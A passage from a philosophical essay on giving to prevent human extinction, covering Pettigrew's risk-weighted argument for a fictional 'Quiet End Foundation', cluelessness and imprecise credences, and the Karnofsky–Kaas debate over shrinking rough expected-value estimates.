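If the charity does make extinction less likely, V is the value of the future it protects. All the earlier calculations took V to be positive, but the philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2022) argues in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* that risk-averse people may have to treat V as negative.

He imagines a donor with three options. She can give to the Happy Future Fund, which lowers the probability of extinction by one in 100,000. She can give to the Quiet End Foundation, which seeks a painless end to humanity and raises the probability by the same amount. Or she can do nothing. (Both charities are fictional. His text puts the change at one in ten thousand, but his formulas use 10^-5.)

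Pettigrew sorts the possible futures into four groups. In the first two, humanity lasts another billion years with ten billion people alive at any time. Most of these people are extraordinarily happy in the first group and constantly miserable in the second. The third group covers everything in between, and in the fourth humanity dies out within a century. One unit of value is a year of life at the highest level of happiness, and he assumes that misery can be as bad as happiness is good.

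When the Happy Future Fund makes extinction less likely, the other three futures, including the long miserable one, become more likely in proportion to their starting probabilities. This hardly changes the gift's expected value, because the long happy future starts out a hundred times as probable as the long miserable one. The gift is worth about a billion years of extraordinarily happy life.

Pettigrew denies that people have to maximise expected value. A birdwatcher is choosing between two nature reserves. At one she is certain to see 49 new species, and at the other she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. She would enjoy each new species equally. The second reserve has the higher expected value, by 50 to 49, yet it seems quite reasonable for her to choose the first.

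To allow for such choices, Pettigrew uses the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory. One way to do the calculation is to begin with the worst outcome and add each possible improvement on it. If the outcomes from worst to best have values u₁, u₂ and u₃ and probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the option is worth

u₁ + R(p₂ + p₃) × (u₂ − u₁) + R(p₃) × (u₃ − u₂)

The function R represents the person's attitude to risk. If R(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected value. Pettigrew's main example of a moderately cautious person has R(p) = p^1.5. For her, an even chance counts as 0.35 instead of 0.5, so the second reserve is worth about as much as seeing 35 species for certain.

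The effect is far stronger when the best outcome is very unlikely. The table shows the same function applied to Pettigrew's four futures, with his values and starting probabilities.

| Future | Value | Probability | Share of expected value | Weight for a cautious person | Share of risk-weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 10^-5 | 10^14 | 3.2 × 10^-8 | 3.2 × 10^11 |
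| In between | 10^11 | 0.99 | 10^11 | 0.985 | 10^11 |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.015 | 150 |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 10^-7 | −10^12 | 1.5 × 10^-7 | −1.5 × 10^12 |

Pettigrew's cautious donor cuts the weight of the long happy future by a factor of about 300 and raises that of the long miserable one by half. The happy future's hundred-to-one advantage is then too small to keep the risk-weighted total from being negative, and a gift to the Happy Future Fund lowers that total further, by about nine million units. The donor should therefore rank the Quiet End Foundation first, doing nothing second and the Happy Future Fund last.

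### How far the verdict depends on the inputs

Pettigrew finds that the ranking stays the same when the probability of extinction or the size of the gift's effect changes. It is much more sensitive to the probabilities of the two long futures, for which there is almost no evidence. If the long miserable future has a probability of one in 30 million instead of one in 10 million, the same cautious donor should prefer the Happy Future Fund.

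She should also prefer it if both long futures are more likely than Pettigrew supposes. If the ratio between them stays at a hundred to one, the verdict reverses once the probability of the long happy future rises above about one in 10,000, because her caution then discounts that future less. For a more cautious donor, with an exponent of 2, the threshold is about 1%. Many people who work to prevent extinction would consider a long happy future more likely than that, so the argument may be least persuasive to the people it is meant to challenge.

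The answer also depends on the values assigned to the outcomes. Pettigrew considers the possibility that art, science and other achievements make the long happy future better than its happiness alone would. If they multiply its value by about three, the donor with an exponent of 1.5 should again favour the Happy Future Fund. With an exponent of 1.6, even a factor of eight isn't enough.

A long human future may look worse if we count other creatures. Pettigrew points out that while human life has improved over the past few centuries, the average welfare of livestock has fallen sharply and their numbers have risen. A long future might contain vast numbers of miserable animals or miserable artificial minds.

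In an earlier version of the argument, set out in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, Pettigrew (2022) assumes instead that a gift adds one unit of probability to the long miserable future for every three it adds to the long happy future. He gives the example of virologists who make viruses more dangerous so that they can prepare treatments and vaccines. Anyone who obtained such a virus could hold whole societies to ransom. He sees similar dangers in research on AI safety and nuclear safety, where describing the worst misuse of a technology may provide a blueprint for it.

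With the numbers he chose for that version, a gift to the Happy Future Fund raises expected value by two billion units but lowers risk-weighted value by about 1.5 billion. However, those numbers also imply that the gift makes the long miserable future 10% more likely and the long happy one only 0.03% more likely. A donor has little reason to accept the result if they doubt that protective work raises the chance of a miserable future by so much more, in proportion, than the chance of a happy one.

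Misery could also outweigh happiness for someone who is not averse to risk. Pettigrew notes that some people think the worst suffering is worse than the greatest happiness is good. For the gift to have negative expected value, that suffering would have to be about three times as bad in the earlier version and about a hundred times as bad in the later one.

### Choosing on behalf of other people

So far the argument applies only to cautious donors. Pettigrew uses a story about eight climbers roped together to extend it to everyone. Their leader must decide whether to attempt a section where a fall would badly injure them all, and she has no time to consult the others. All eight care equally about reaching the summit and about avoiding injury, but three are cautious enough to want to turn back.

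Pettigrew thinks she should turn back. He infers that when a choice could harm other people, the chooser should give extra weight to the attitudes of the more cautious among them. Most people seem risk-averse, and future people probably will be too. If so, even a bold donor may have to choose cautiously on their behalf, which could mean favouring the Quiet End Foundation.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, explain the climbing case more simply. The leader should turn back because she would otherwise expose people to a serious risk of harm without their consent. Consent also explains why a surgeon may perform a risky operation that is beneficial in expectation if the patient has agreed to it, even if the surgeon doesn't know the patient's general attitude to risk. Pettigrew's principle seems to forbid the operation, since the patient might be very cautious.

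They also argue that his principle breaks down when a choice affects who will exist. Suppose a woman can either have a child in her turbulent twenties, with equal chances of a very happy or a very unhappy life, or wait and have a different child in her stable thirties, who is sure to have a satisfactory life. The earlier child would grow up cautious and the later one bold. Either choice then turns out to be wrong, because the earlier child's caution implies that she should have waited, and the later child's boldness implies that she should have gone ahead. Efforts against extinction also affect who will live, so the same problem arises.

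Kowalczyk and Venkatesh point out that a cautious donor who is simply following her own attitude to risk has better options than hastening extinction. She could work against threats that might make a long future miserable, such as permanent totalitarianism, war and factory farming. However cautious she is, shifting a given amount of probability from a long miserable future to a good one is better than shifting it to extinction. They add that humanity would not die out voluntarily, because most people want children. Anyone trying to hasten extinction would probably have to use destructive means, which could also make lasting misery more likely.

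Pettigrew partly anticipates this point by considering a version in which both charities spend some of the money on improving whatever future there is. A relatively small shift in spending then leads the donor with an exponent of 1.5 to prefer the Happy Future Fund, though a more cautious donor may need a very large one.

### Objections to the decision theory

Other critics might reject Buchak's theory itself. Pettigrew discusses a case in which Sheila chooses on each of two days between seeing 49 new species for certain and taking an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The migration that makes one day's gamble fail ensures that the other day's succeeds. She sees 98 species if she plays safe twice, but is certain to see 100 if she gambles twice. A theory that recommends the safe option each time therefore seems to leave her worse off whatever happens.

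Pettigrew replies that if Sheila knows about both choices in advance, she can foresee that gambling on the first day will lead her to gamble on the second. She will then compare 98 species for certain with 100 for certain, and gamble. If she doesn't know, he doesn't find the result troubling, because people who maximise expected value can also end up with a losing pair of bets when new evidence changes their credences between the two.

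Kowalczyk and Venkatesh describe a stranger case with two planets. Each civilisation has a 30% chance of ending in dystopia and a 70% chance of ending in utopia, and both would end the same way. A sufficiently cautious donor considers this gamble unacceptable on either planet. If humanity waits, it has an even chance of gaining the technology to prevent the gamble on the other planet. Yet with R(p) = p², hastening humanity's extinction at once scores −2 and waiting scores −15.5, so she should hasten extinction, even though this gives up the chance to prevent a gamble she considers unacceptable. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh leave open whether this is a strong enough reason to abandon the theory.

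A more direct objection appeals to intuitions, since risk-weighted theory gets much of its appeal from intuitions about ordinary cases like Sheila's trip. Few people would end humanity to remove a one in ten million chance of a miserable future when a wonderful one is a hundred times as likely. If intuitions count in the theory's favour, this one must count against it. But expected value also gives strange results at such stakes, as Bostrom's famous sentence shows.

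Pettigrew does not recommend giving to a Quiet End Foundation. He says he doesn't know what overall conclusion to draw, and hopes only that people will think harder about the role of risk in moral decisions.

The woman can't use his model to justify keeping her $1,000. It might give her a reason to refuse a charity that works only to keep humanity alive. But a cautious person should rank a successful effort against lasting misery above doing nothing, so the model would support giving to a different charity.

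The value of survival could also change over time. In *A good exit*, Handfield argues that the impartial reasons for prolonging the species will probably reverse and favour an earlier end. The main reasons for continuing will then be the particular attachments and projects of the last few generations. He expects our descendants to face this conflict, so it doesn't follow that preventing extinction this century would be bad.

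A donor who gives the distant future little weight, as Thorstad does, can set most of these doubts aside. If she removes the two long futures from Pettigrew's table, a gift to the Happy Future Fund has positive value even for a cautious person, because the in-between future is much better than extinction within a century. She still has to judge whether the charity's work is more likely to prevent a catastrophe than to cause one.

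## Choosing when no single probability is justified

Suppose the woman studies the charity for a month and still can't say whether its work is more likely to prevent a catastrophe or to cause one, because she has found reasons on both sides and doesn't know how to compare them. Two quick answers would avoid this difficulty. One is that her ignorance makes the gift's expected value exactly zero, so she can ignore it. The other is that she already has a usable probability, which we could find by offering her a bet.

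### Whether ignorance makes the expected value zero

The sceptic in the Nuclear Threat Initiative thread gave the first answer, that someone who would take either side of an even bet should value the gift at zero. This treats ignorance as a credence of exactly 50%, so even slight evidence can change the conclusion. Suppose the gift will change the risk of extinction by 10^-9 in one direction or the other, and the woman then learns that a respected diplomat has praised the charity. If that moves her credence that the gift will help from 50% to 50.1%, the expected reduction in risk becomes 2 × 10^-12, which is worth 20,000 lives on Bostrom's figure of 10^16 lives on Earth. By her own arithmetic, she should now give. If she still has no idea what to think, her credence was never exactly 50%.

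*Axiological Cluelessness* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, applies similar reasoning to the value of the future. It cites Philip Tetlock's finding that the accuracy of expert political predictions declines towards chance about five years out, and argues that people may know nothing about how good the world will be in thousands or millions of years. If so, they should assign equal probability to good and bad futures, which makes the expected value of the far future zero. The value of preventing extinction then comes only from saving the roughly eight billion people it would kill. The paper concludes that, on this assumption, efforts to prevent extinction do less good per dollar than certain health charities.

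But even odds of a good or a bad future don't give an expected value of zero unless the good futures are exactly as good as the bad ones are bad. For example, equal chances of +3 and −1 average to +1. Forecasting poorly is also different from having no evidence. People generally try to make their lives better, which is some reason to expect more good than bad, though according to the paper such tendencies probably won't last for millions of years.

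### What a forced bet reveals

The defenders in the thread gave the second answer, since anyone forced to offer odds has to name a number. In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves allows that this answer may be complete. On this view, each person settles on a credence by whatever means, calculates expected values from it, and has no further reason to feel lost. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, treats feeling lost as a sign that the credence is fragile, meaning that more thought or evidence could easily change it.

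The reply shows that the woman can always act as if she had a probability, but not that her evidence supports the one she names. With the same gift and the same 10^16 lives, the gift saves 200,000 lives in expectation if her credence is 51% and loses 200,000 if it is 49%. If she would name either number depending on her mood, her bet reveals that mood rather than what her evidence supports.

It also assumes that a person's bets fit together. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) discusses a case from Daniel Ellsberg in which an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather win $100 on red than on black, which suggests they expect fewer than 30 black balls. The same people would rather win on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests they expect more than 30 black balls. No single probability fits both choices.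 Some philosophers call this a mistake, while others think it reasonable to prefer known odds.

*Should you go with your best guess?* (DiGiovanni 2025) argues that people should sometimes decline to say whether one outcome is more likely than another, less likely or equally likely. A later post, *Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni 2026), answers the forced-bet reply by arguing that someone who has to choose will choose something, but this doesn't show that she has an impartial reason to choose it. That seems right, though it leaves open how she should choose.

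### Ignorance with and without symmetry

In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), the philosopher James Lenman based an objection to consequentialism, the view that only an act's consequences make it right or wrong, on this kind of ignorance. Mogensen illustrates the objection with Johann Kühberger, who said he had once saved Adolf Hitler, then a boy, from drowning in the Danube.

Lenman's argument assumes that an act's effects continue as long as history does, that people can foresee hardly any of them, and that a moral theory must be able to guide choices. Small acts have large effects because they change which children people have. In Greaves's example, helping an old woman across a road delays other people by a few seconds, and some of them conceive a different child as a result. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare set out the starkest version of the argument, in which consequentialists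 can hardly tell whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust.

Greaves agrees with much of this. The effects don't fade, since each of those children lives a whole life and may have descendants. We can't expect the effects to cancel out either. If an act had a million independent effects, each equally likely to do one unit of good or one of harm, the total would typically be about 1,000 units from zero.

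However, effects can cancel in an expected value calculation even if they don't cancel in reality. For every story in which helping the old woman leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. The two stories cancel in the calculation, which leaves the ordinary good of helping her. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and doesn't think it is a problem.

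Lenman objects that the calculation relies on the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. The principle can give contradictory probabilities. If a stranger is about to take a book from a shelf, dividing the possibilities into "red" and "not red" gives red a probability of one half, while listing ten colours gives it one tenth. Greaves replies that this refutes only an unrestricted version of the principle. Statisticians rely on something similar to interpret medical trials, and few people reject medical advice because of it. *Consequentialism and cluelessness*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that shares its title with Lenman's paper, argues that no such principle is necessary, because the life saved is a reason to save a child and Lenman has offered no reason against it that could compete.

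The woman with $1,000 faces what Greaves calls complex cluelessness. This arises when three things are true:

- there are reasons to think that one act's unforeseeable effects will tend to be much better
- there are other reasons to think the same about its rival
- it is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other

Suppose a donor is considering a charity that publicises the danger of engineered viruses. The publicity may persuade governments to stockpile vaccines, but it may also give a terrorist an idea. She has no comparable reason to think that keeping her money would do either. Because the two considerations are of different kinds, she has no reason to assume that they balance.

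*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a discussion note on Greaves's paper, argues that the distinction between the two kinds fails and that the problem is worse than she believes. But Greaves notes that choosing a degree, having children and even giving up caffeine can meet all three conditions, yet most people make such choices without much distress. She suggests that donors may be taking their discomfort too seriously, or that the three conditions don't explain it.

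### One example under three rules

If the woman's evidence is too poor to support a single probability, a set of probabilities, called an imprecise credence, can represent what she believes. The set contains every exact credence her evidence leaves open, and the gift has an expected value under each one.

Suppose the gift's net effect across these credences ranges from raising the risk of extinction by 2 × 10^-10 to lowering it by 3 × 10^-10. If we count only the eight billion people now alive, the gift is worth between −1.6 and +2.4 lives. For now, assume giving to the health charity instead is worth 0.2 lives on every credence in the set.

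| Rule | Verdict | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Permit any act that no single rival beats on every credence | Either charity | Moving the whole range above or below 0.2 lives |
| Choose the act with the best worst case | The health charity | Raising the bottom of the range above 0.2 lives |
| Choose the act with the highest midpoint | The extinction charity, at 0.4 lives | Dropping the bottom of the range below −2 lives |

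Her evidence and values are the same in every row, so the difference comes only from the rule. She could also mix the last two rules by giving some weight to the worst case and the rest to the best. The health charity then ranks higher if the worst case gets more than 55% of the weight. Greaves considers a stricter rule, which permits an act only if no alternative does better on any credence. That rule forbids both charities and leaves the woman in a dilemma. Greaves prefers to say that it may be indeterminate which act is permissible, because this seems to her the most promising explanation of why such choices feel so uncomfortable.

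None of the rules in the table allows an impartial giver to keep the $1,000, because keeping it saves nobody, while giving it to the health charity saves 0.2 lives whichever credence is used.

The first rule, which decision theorists call maximality, appeals to Mogensen because it doesn't require a preference that the evidence doesn't support. Its main weakness is in sequences of choices. In a case from the philosopher Adam Elga, a person with a wide range of credences about some claim is offered two bets, one after the other. One pays $15 if the claim is false and costs $10 if it is true, and the other has the reverse terms. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5, but maximality permits her to refuse both. Mogensen replies that anyone who calls this irrational must deny that a series of choices is rational whenever each choice in it is rational.

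Donors could have the same problem. Maximality permits the woman to give $1,000 to the extinction charity this year and $1,000 to its opponents next year. If the second gift exactly undoes the first, she achieves nothing, whereas two gifts to the health charity would have saved 0.4 lives.

The worst-case rule avoids Elga's problem for someone who plans ahead, but it makes her act as if the most pessimistic estimate of every option were correct. The midpoint rule is less pessimistic but no better supported. It averages two guesses about the ends of a range into one exact number, which is the kind of precision she was trying to avoid.

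Rinard argues in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision* that representing complete ignorance with every credence from 0 to 1 can prevent a person from learning from experience. New evidence moves each credence to a value that another credence held before, so the set as a whole stays the same.

### Whether the health charity is any safer

The example assumed the health charity would save 0.2 lives for certain, which ignores its long-run effects. Greaves's main case of complex cluelessness is the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides mosquito nets. A child who survives adds one person to the population for perhaps sixty years and may have children. But parents who expect their children to survive may have fewer of them, and Mogensen finds that studies disagree about whether this fully offsets the lives saved. If the population grows, the additional people would put more strain on the environment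 but also produce more inventions. Foreign donations may also weaken the pressure on governments to provide health care themselves.

Mogensen compares the nets with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which arranges treats for critically ill children. An average wish costs about $7,500, more than GiveWell's estimate of the cost of saving a life. He argues that an impartial donor still need not prefer the nets. He assumes that nearly all the difference in expected value between two acts lies in the distant future, and that the evidence about that future is ambiguous enough for some reasonable credence to favour the wishes. He also assumes that nobody can rule out maximality, which permits either gift if even one credence in the set favours the wishes.

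Maximality matters more when there are other charities to choose from. A stricter rule permits an act only if it is the best available on at least one credence. On a credence that makes the nets harmful because they increase the population, funding family planning might well be better than granting wishes. If, on every credence against the nets, some other charity is better than Make-A-Wish, the stricter rule excludes Make-A-Wish, while maximality may still permit it.

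Mogensen admits that he can't prove that credences must spread so widely, and that his case rests largely on intuition. He is inclined to believe that the usual rankings of charities are correct, but he can't find a decision theory that supports them without understating the uncertainty. A critic could therefore argue that one of his premises is probably false, because it is more obvious that saving lives is better than granting wishes than that all his premises are true. DiGiovanni replies that the total consequences of an act are too complex for anyone's intuition about them to be such strong evidence.

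How safe a choice the nets are depends on how many lives are at stake. If only people now alive count, an indirect effect on the risk of extinction outweighs 0.2 lives once it exceeds the break-even effect of 2.5 × 10^-11. A billion dollars' worth of nets would have to move the risk up or down by more than 0.0025 percentage points, which would be surprising. With 10^16 future lives, the break-even effect falls to 2 × 10^-17, or two in a hundred billion for the billion dollars, and it is hard to see how anyone could rule out an effect that small.

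A sceptic who accepts the vast stakes therefore can't treat the nets as a safe alternative, because their indirect effects could outweigh the lives they save. If she rejects those stakes, the nets remain a fairly reliable choice, though their effects on population and politics could still matter to people now alive. The extinction charity's effects are uncertain too, so its defender can't simply claim the advantage. Mogensen says that good evidence about such efforts doesn't exist and isn't on its way, and he doubts that maximality will turn out to require them.

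### Outcomes nobody has thought of

*Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness*, a short critique, argues that Mogensen still understates the uncertainty because he leaves out important considerations that nobody has discovered yet. DiGiovanni centres a separate argument on such undiscovered considerations. Someone who is merely uncertain can list the possible outcomes and doubts only how likely they are, whereas someone who is unaware can't complete the list, or can describe some outcomes only so vaguely that one description covers both wonderful and terrible futures.

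DiGiovanni's argument has three premises:

1. To prefer one act to another on impartial grounds, people need some reason to think that an idealised version of themselves, able to add up every consequence, would give it the higher expected value.
2. If their understanding of the consequences is too coarse, they have no such reason.
3. Their understanding of the total consequences of any act is in fact that coarse.

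DiGiovanni (2025) therefore concludes in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* that nobody has an impartial justification for preferring any act to any other. DiGiovanni counts one option as better than another only if it comes out ahead under every plausible way of filling in the vague outcomes. DiGiovanni applies this test to an effort to make AI safer and finds that the effort does good under some reasonable estimates and harm under others.

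DiGiovanni argues that people can't assume the unknown effects cancel out just because nobody knows which way they point, since discovering one effect should change what people believe about the rest, which would break the symmetry. Altruists have also repeatedly found considerations that reversed their view of whether something was beneficial, so there are probably more to find. The considerations they find may be unrepresentative, because people are more likely to think of hypotheses that interest them.

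DiGiovanni lists an objection from Ngo that is hard to dismiss. People also make everyday decisions without a precise model or complete list of the consequences, yet nobody concludes that they are clueless about what to have for dinner. DiGiovanni replies that the problem arises only when a comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. In ordinary decisions, people understand the mechanisms better and have a record of success.

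This is a reasonable place to draw the line, but efforts to prevent extinction fall on both sides of it. Astronomers who search for asteroids understand the orbits they track, but it is much harder to say how a conference on future technology changes the risk. In both cases, people know very little about what humanity would do with the time it gained.

Lewis defends best guesses by arguing that people's intuitions need only be slightly better than chance. In the earlier example, being 51.25% confident that the gift lowered the risk was enough to match the health charity. DiGiovanni replies that nobody has direct evidence of even this much accuracy, because nobody has observed the total consequences of an act. Success at short-term forecasting offers some support, but it is unclear how much. The reply has less force if the woman counts only people now alive, because she then needs to predict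 only what happens within a lifetime, and forecasters can test their accuracy over at least the first few years of that period.

The dispute continues. In August 2026, the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* collected nearly thirty responses to DiGiovanni's series, including at least two objections to maximality.

Some people would set aside the consequences they can't judge and decide based on the rest, an approach known as bracketing. DiGiovanni thinks that anyone who accepts this should arguably favour causes with near-term benefits. The woman would still count the nets' 0.2 lives, but almost none of the extinction charity's benefit, because she can't judge the effect it is meant to have. But the result depends on how she divides up the consequences. If she sets aside only what happens after 2100 and thinks that the charity probably makes this century safer, she would still count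 its benefit to people now alive.

### Whether keeping the money avoids the problem

Keeping her $1,000 also has uncertain effects, though the woman might think it the safest course because every gift is so uncertain. It looks safe because the calculation sets the value of keeping the money at zero and compares every other option with that. If she spends the money on a holiday, she will delay strangers, support an airline and change who meets whom. Most of those effects are cases of simple cluelessness, but some, such as the emissions from her flight, tend in a particular direction.

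The worst-case rule is especially sensitive to the choice of zero. Suppose, leaving the extinction charity aside, that a gift to the health charity is worth between −1 and +1.4 lives relative to keeping the money, once she includes long-run effects. Under the rule, she should keep the money, since zero is better than −1. But if she measures from the gift instead, keeping the money is worth between −1.4 and +1, and under the same rule she should give. She could avoid this by comparing total outcomes for the world, but then keeping the money would no longer look certain. Maximality avoids the problem because it compares the options on one credence at a time, and it permits either choice.

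She could also save the money until people understand the risks better, which DiGiovanni mentions as one of the cautious strategies that might survive the argument. A commenter on the forum post *Andreas Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness* warns that anyone who accumulates resources indefinitely may become a target for groups with military or political power, but this is hardly a worry with $1,000. More seriously, waiting helps only if she eventually learns enough to compare the options, and on DiGiovanni's account her understanding of their total consequences may always be too coarse for that.

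If the long-run effects of every option are this uncertain, maximality permits the woman to keep her $1,000 or give it to either charity, so she can't cite maximality to criticise someone who gives. DiGiovanni stresses that other values, such as honesty and compassion, still matter under such cluelessness. Her choice may then rest on her wish for a holiday or on her concern for children who will otherwise sleep without nets.

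## Why high but shaky estimates are marked down

Suppose the charity answers the woman's doubts with a calculation. It estimates that her $1,000 will save 50 lives in expectation, 250 times as many as the health charity would. She finds no mistake in the arithmetic, but most of the inputs are guesses.

The third premise of her argument is that estimates like this are unreliable. That alone doesn't make 50 too high, but Karnofsky gave a reason to lower such estimates anyway in *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally*, a 2011 post on the GiveWell blog. He argued that donors shouldn't rank charities by rough estimates, even if the estimates are too low as often as too high. For example, a man who can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit might wildly guess that giving $1,000 to medical research would save two lives. If he goes by the estimates alone, he should let the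 child drown and give the money to the researchers.

### How shrinkage works

Most people would choose a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars over a new one with three reviews averaging 5. When Karnofsky wrote, BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers, handled such cases by treating every beer as if it had ten extra reviews at 3.66 stars, the site's average. The same rule would give the new restaurant about 3.97 stars and the established one 4.70. This adjustment, called shrinkage, moves a noisy estimate towards what one expected beforehand. It moves the estimate further when there is less evidence behind it.

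A charity has no reviews to count, so Karnofsky uses two bell curves. One is the woman's prior, which describes how much good she expects $1,000 to do before she sees this charity's figures. He sets the average charity at 0 and measures in standard deviations, so a charity at 1 is better than about 84% of the others. The second curve describes the error in the estimate. If the estimate is x and its error has a standard deviation of s, then by Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising beliefs on new evidence, her final estimate should be

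x/(1 + s²)

An estimate of 10 becomes 8 if s is 0.5, 5 if s is 1, and about 0.1 if s is 10. The charity doesn't have to be dishonest or optimistic for this to happen. Ordinary charities are common and extraordinary ones are rare, so when a very rough calculation gives a spectacular answer, the likeliest explanation is an ordinary charity and a large error. (Picking the highest of many rough estimates makes such errors more likely still.)

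### When a larger claim earns less belief

With back-of-the-envelope guesses, the error tends to grow with the answer. In GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, his second post of 2011, Karnofsky assumes that the error is always as large as the estimate. However high the estimate is, its error then leaves a 16% chance that the charity is really average or worse. Setting s equal to x gives a final estimate of

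x/(1 + x²)

This reaches its maximum of 0.5 when x is 1, and then falls. The table compares it with two other cases.

| Initial estimate | Final estimate if the error is 1 | Final estimate if the error equals the estimate | Final estimate from four independent estimates, each as rough as that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.38 |
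| 100 | 50 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

A larger claim can deserve less belief because a calculation that could easily be off by 100 would look much the same whether the charity's true value was 0, 1 or 2. The woman learns almost nothing from it about where the charity falls in the ordinary range, so she keeps her earlier belief. Karnofsky finds this natural. He would have suspected a mistake if his own figures had shown that mosquito nets save a life for a hundredth of a cent.

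The last column shows why Karnofsky prefers to check a charity from several angles. When k independent estimates agree, the peak moves from 1 to √k and its height rises from 0.5 to √k/2. But formal calculations usually share data and assumptions, so they aren't independent. He therefore recommends working more like an investigative journalist, looking for places where a charity's story might not match reality.

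In the comments, Toby Ord doubted that errors grow as quickly as the model assumes. Karnofsky correctly answered that any error proportional to the estimate produces the same shape. If the error is half the estimate, for example, the results match the table's last column. Ron Noble objected that, under the model, the more impressive a charity looks, the more seriously a donor must consider that it is one of the worst ever. His objection holds for the bell curve, where an estimate of 1,000 with an error of 1,000 leaves a 2% chance that the true value is below −1,000.

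Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute, had objected to an example in the first post, in which an estimate of 10 with an error of 1 shrinks to 5. If the prior and the error are both right, an estimate that high should turn up less than once in a trillion tries. Yudkowsky thought that anyone who saw such a result should conclude that one of the assumptions was wrong, instead of settling on a value halfway between the prior's mean and the estimate.

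### The metawidget

The institute, by then called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), paid for the fullest reply, Kaas (2013), *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*. The paper argues that competent efforts to prevent extinction are probably still the best use of a donor's money.

Kaas begins with an example that favours Karnofsky. A donor is considering a gift to the Center for Inventing Metawidgets, and sees three possibilities:

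- a 4,999 in 10,000 chance that metawidgets can't exist, for a return of 0
- a 5,000 in 10,000 chance that they are modestly useful, for a return of 1
- a 1 in 10,000 chance that they do something wonderful, such as curing lung cancer, for a return of 100

The expected return is 0.51, nearly all of it from the possible return of 1. The donor then commissions an analysis that gives the right answer half the time and otherwise picks one of the three answers at random. It estimates a return of 100. This result is four times as likely if the true return is 100 as if it is 0 or 1, so the chance of a cure rises to about 1 in 2,500. But the expected return rises only to 0.54.

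If the cure were worth 100,000 instead of 100, the same analysis would leave an expected return of about 40, nearly all of it from the cure. Shrinkage holds down extreme claims only if the probability of extreme returns falls faster than their size grows. Karnofsky called this the crucial question in 2011 and thought reasonable priors do behave this way.

Kaas also warns against counting the prior twice. Suppose the charity's analysts got a raw figure of 10, thought it too good to be true and published 5. If the woman shares their prior but treats 5 as a raw figure with an error of 1, she will cut it again to 2.5. She should adjust a published estimate only where her prior differs from the one the analysts used. Karnofsky replied that he had never recommended making the same correction twice. Kaas considered his own objection minor and accepted that an intuitive adjustment might still be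 better than taking an estimate at face value.

### Priors that nearly rule out success

Kaas's main objection is that shrinkage can turn efforts against extinction from good ideas into bad ones only if the prior nearly rules out high returns. On Karnofsky's bell curve, a charity ten standard deviations above average is about 10^22 times less likely than an average one.

Carl Shulman, a commenter on the second post, pointed out that such a prior fails on past cases. Vaccination in poor countries appears to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical charitable spending in rich ones. If charities followed a bell curve, fewer than one in hundreds of billions would be more than seven standard deviations above the average. A donor who believed this could never accept that smallpox vaccination did far more good than ordinary charity, because she would think an error or a hoax more likely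 however strong the evidence was.

Karnofsky agreed that a bell curve for lives saved is unreasonable, and suggested a log-normal prior, in which the logarithm of the good done follows a bell curve. A charity is then as likely to be ten times better than the typical one as ten times worse. Kaas argues that this weakens Karnofsky's conclusion, because the best charities pull the average up. If one standard deviation is a factor of 2.7 and a typical charity does 1 unit of good, the average is about 1.65. An estimate ten standard deviations above the typical charity is about 22,000 units. Combining it with the prior lowers it to about 190 units if the estimate's error is one standard deviation, and to 1.8 if the error is ten.

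If the error grows with the estimate on this scale too, the final figure peaks at about 2.2 units and then falls back towards 1.65. This is consistent with Karnofsky's report that his own log-normal version gave much the same picture as before. But the final figure falls only if the errors keep growing, so that a claim of 10^20 times the typical charity's effect could easily be wrong by a factor of 10^20. If rough calculations are usually wrong by a factor of a thousand or so, whatever their answer, a larger claim always leads to a larger final estimate, though the final estimate may grow very slowly.

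Shulman's other objection, the "charity doomsday argument", also applies to log-normal priors. If humanity has a good chance of lasting for a very long time, then some efforts, such as tracking asteroids, are immensely effective. The prior implies that no charity is that effective, so humanity is probably doomed. That is a strange conclusion to draw from a view about charities. Karnofsky replied that a person can expect humanity to survive without thinking that a donation to any of today's charities makes much difference, because the risk may be low to begin with or many small actions may reduce it.

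Kaas tries a prior with a thicker tail, in which the chance that a charity saves at least X lives per million dollars falls as X^-1.5. If every charity saves at least ten, one in 1,000 saves 1,000 or more, and one in a million saves 100,000 or more. The second return is 100 times as large but 1,000 times less likely, so a donor needs evidence about ten times as strong to favour it. That is demanding but possible, especially since most of those million charities are obviously not trying to do anything so ambitious.

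Karnofsky also defended his sceptical prior from experience, saying that few actions that a quick calculation would have rated enormously valuable had turned out well. Kaas considers this moderate evidence at best. If ten projects each had a 10% chance of an enormous success, all ten would fail about a third of the time.

### The asteroid survey

Not every estimate in this field is mostly guesswork. Asteroids as large as the one linked to the extinction of the dinosaurs strike about once in a hundred million years. If every such impact would end humanity, and smaller ones would kill nobody, the risk is one in a million per century. Kaas rounds the world's population to ten billion, so removing that risk for a century saves 10,000 living people in expectation. Astronomers had ruled out an imminent impact of this size for roughly $100 million, or $10,000 per life. (Deflecting an asteroid would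 have cost more, but the chance of having to do so was tiny.)

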